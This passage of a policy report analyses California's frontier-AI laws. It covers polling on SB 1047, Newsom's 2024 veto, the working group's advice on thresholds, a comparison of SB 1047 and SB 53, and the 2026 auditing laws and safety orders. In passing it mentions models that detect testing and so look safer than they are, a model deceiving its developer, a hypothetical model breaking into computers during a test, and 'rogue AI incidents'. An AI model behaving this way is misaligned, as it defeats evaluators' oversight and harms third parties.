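The Chamber's question was the most misleading. The final bill gave the main regulatory work to an existing agency, and a start-up that could spend more than $100 million on computing for one model was not small. In the question, the Chamber also called regulations like SB 1047 "burdensome" and mentioned companies leaving the state, but didn't mention safety tests or catastrophes.

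The sponsors' questions were more accurate but also one-sided. They listed frightening harms and reasonable-sounding precautions but left out the costs and objections, so it is not surprising that more than three quarters of people said yes. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's question was plainer, and support in its polls rose from about 59 percent in July to 65 percent in early August and 70 percent at the end of the month.

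These polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety tests for powerful AI. They are much weaker evidence that voters knew or cared about SB 1047 itself, and none of the four questions in the table included arguments both for and against the bill.

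## What Newsom signed afterwards and what it shows about the veto

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It defines frontier models by the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, although Newsom had objected to judging models by their size. His later decisions therefore help test the reasons he gave in 2024.

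### What the working group said about thresholds

The working group that Newsom set up after the veto published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report did not argue for or against any bill, but its section on "scoping", or deciding whom a law should cover, dealt directly with Newsom's main objection.

Lawmakers can decide which AI developers a law covers based on facts about the company (such as its number of employees), the cost of building a model, the model's test results or the model's effect on the world (such as its number of users). The group advised lawmakers to start from the purpose of the law. An exemption for small companies makes sense if they want to protect start-ups, but they might use tests of dangerous capabilities if they want to prevent misuse.

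The group was most critical of thresholds based on the developer, which it called "generally undesirable". The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small firm could build a powerful model, and a law that counted employees might classify even OpenAI and Anthropic as small. The same law might cover a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI.

It was more favourable to training compute as a threshold. There are fairly reliable ways to measure it, developers can estimate it before they start training, and companies that run data centres may be able to check the figure. But different kinds of models need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms soon make any fixed threshold out of date. Compute also gives no information about how people will use a model. Developers had recently begun to improve their models by using more compute to run them, which a training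 threshold doesn't count, and distillation made the relevant compute even harder to count.

The group concluded that training compute "should not be used alone". It said that if lawmakers used compute at all, it might work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserved closer scrutiny.

This supports Newsom's view that size is a poor measure of danger, but it is a weak argument against SB 1047, which used size as a first filter and then required developers to investigate the risk. In describing the bill's threshold, Bommasani and colleagues also mentioned the $100 million cost but not the 10^26 operations.

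The report also identified a problem with Newsom's preferred test of "actual risks". Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a law based on test results can't easily impose duties before training. SB 1047's security and planning duties started before training, when compute and cost were among the few things a developer could estimate. The group thought thresholds based on risk tests or real-world impact were promising, but it was unclear which tests to trust, and a company that publishes its model's weights may not know how many people use the model.

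Newsom had also asked for better evidence, and the group had more of it than was available in 2024. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of their field. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. New evidence also showed that models could often detect when they were being tested, which might make them look safer than they were. The group added that evidence could include more than past harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. SB 1047's supporters had used the same kind of reasoning.

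### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" in its September analysis. The table compares the version of SB 53 in that analysis with the final version of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, for general-purpose models only |
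| Cost or revenue test | Computing for training cost more than $100 million | Main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and models acting with little oversight, at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Developers publish their own approach to testing, follow it and summarise the results |
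| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down copies they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; the attorney general could sue for damages | No duty of care; penalties for missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of a model's computing cost, or 30% for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
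| Oversight body | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new board; existing state offices receive reports and suggest updates |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on the risks | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, but it also holds large developers to some of what they publish. Each must write a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. This partly addresses Wiener's complaint in 2024 that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary commitments. However, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company that promises little has few obligations under it. A company can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the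 new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53's penalties are much lower than those in SB 1047, whose maximum for a first violation was at least $10 million. SB 53's $1 million maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million. But SB 1047's penalties applied only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas a developer can be liable under SB 53 just for failing to publish a required document.

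Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. This could matter a lot if companies don't release their most powerful models.

The bill was stricter earlier in 2025. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. It also proposed making developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, without requiring them to have that ability. The September amendments removed the audits and the whistleblower protections for contractors, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee said these changes were meant to address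 opponents' concerns.

The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association wanted further amendments, and said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all opposed SB 1047, were not on the committee's list of opponents, though trade associations often speak for such companies.

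Anthropic had cautiously favoured the final version of SB 1047, but it supported SB 53 outright. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said the new requirements would formalise what it and many competitors were already doing.

### Is SB 53 consistent with the veto?

In his veto letter, Newsom complained that the size threshold missed small but dangerous models and burdened large but harmless ones. SB 53 makes the first problem worse because it covers only general-purpose models. A specialised biology model would be exempt however much computing its developer used, whereas SB 1047 had no such exemption. A company with a very powerful model but less than $500 million in revenue has only the lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic facts about the model.

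The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the working group's warning about DeepSeek and argued that the 2025 bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". Newsom had made a similar argument a year earlier, but he signed the bill anyway. He evidently found a law limited to the largest models acceptable in 2025, so this limit alone probably doesn't explain the veto. The biggest difference between the two bills is how much they required of developers.

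Newsom's defenders have a good reply to the second complaint, which is that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light. SB 1047 would have required the developer of the imaginary model that only summarises documents to test it for critical harms and pay for an annual audit. Under SB 53, a large developer mostly has to publish and follow a policy that it may already have. It is therefore reasonable to accept a rough threshold in SB 53 and reject one in SB 1047.

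But if this reply is right, the duties mattered more than the threshold. It also doesn't address Newsom's 2024 warning about a "false sense of security". SB 53, which covers fewer companies and requires less of them, could just as easily create one.

Newsom had also said that any rules must keep pace with the technology, and SB 53 provides for a yearly review. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it may suggest criteria based on what models can do, but only the legislature can adopt its suggestions. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the threshold number of operations by regulation, without a new law. SB 53 lets reviewers consider a wider range of changes but makes them slower to adopt, so the review is not a strong reason to prefer SB 53.

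The working group's report better explains Newsom's change of position. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) calls the report "an empirical, science-based analysis", which is what the veto letter had asked for. The group's leaders said in the same release that SB 53 moved the state towards the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report. The law includes two of the report's main recommendations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

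However, the final bill followed only some of the group's advice. The group had recommended outside evaluation to check companies' claims, but SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, if they use any. The group had also warned against thresholds based on the developer, and SB 53 added one based on revenue. SB 53 at least does not use compute alone, and the Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the group's draft, preferred compute combined with other measures to a developer-level threshold. But revenue mainly measures whether a company can afford to comply, and is a poor indicator of how dangerous its model is.

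Federal policy had also changed. By the time of the report, President Biden's executive order on AI was no longer in force, and Newsom's office said SB 53 would fill the gap left by the federal government. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes a similar line from his signing message about acting "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The federal change may have made a state law seem more urgent, but it doesn't explain why Newsom preferred a light one, and he had already accepted in 2024 that California might have to act alone.

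Some of the contrast between the bills may come from ordinary negotiation. Wiener had complained that the governor's office did not engage with his office over SB 1047, but a year later, in his statement on SB 53, he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Neither man said in the release which changes the governor's office had requested, and the release did not mention SB 1047 or the argument about small models.

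### Audits and new orders in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. It is too early to judge the law from official figures, because the Office of Emergency Services' first summary of incidents and the attorney general's first report on whistleblowers are not due until 1 January 2027.

One weakness in the law's text is that most types of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a realised catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test, the developer would probably not have to report it to the state unless someone got hurt, the damage exceeded $1 billion or the model had deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have made developers report some dangerous behaviour before it caused harm.

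Newsom returned to outside audits on 9 September 2026, when he signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI models. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and said it put one of the working group's main recommendations into law. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

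Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026, three years before the deadline for the register. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. BSA, a software trade association, wrote that amendments on 24 August had removed the commission and made clear that audits were optional. Like SB 53, SB 813 was weaker by the time it reached Newsom. BSA still opposed SB 813 and AB 1405, while OpenAI supported both.

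This fits the idea that Newsom objected to heavy duties, but it also makes practical sense to approve and register auditors before making anyone hire them. Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic had both raised doubts in 2024 about what auditors would be checking. Illinois, by contrast, is making annual independent audits compulsory for major frontier developers under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported.

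On 18 September 2026, Newsom went further and ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributed the order to alarm over "rogue AI incidents" and said it revived parts of SB 1047. The order weakens the argument that Newsom had a fixed objection to strict duties. He may have thought them premature in 2024 and changed his mind once the incidents provided the evidence he had wanted. The incidents also made voluntary safeguards harder to defend politically.

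He also continued to sign laws on particular uses of AI, consistent with his veto letter. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists bills he signed on 30 September, including one that stops employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline people. Another, AB 1864, makes gene synthesis companies verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out. Someone who designs a virus with AI still needs to make it, so the law addresses some of the danger from small biology models that SB 1047 would have missed, and does so without regulating the models.

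On 18 November, Newsom's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). His term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how much of this to carry out.
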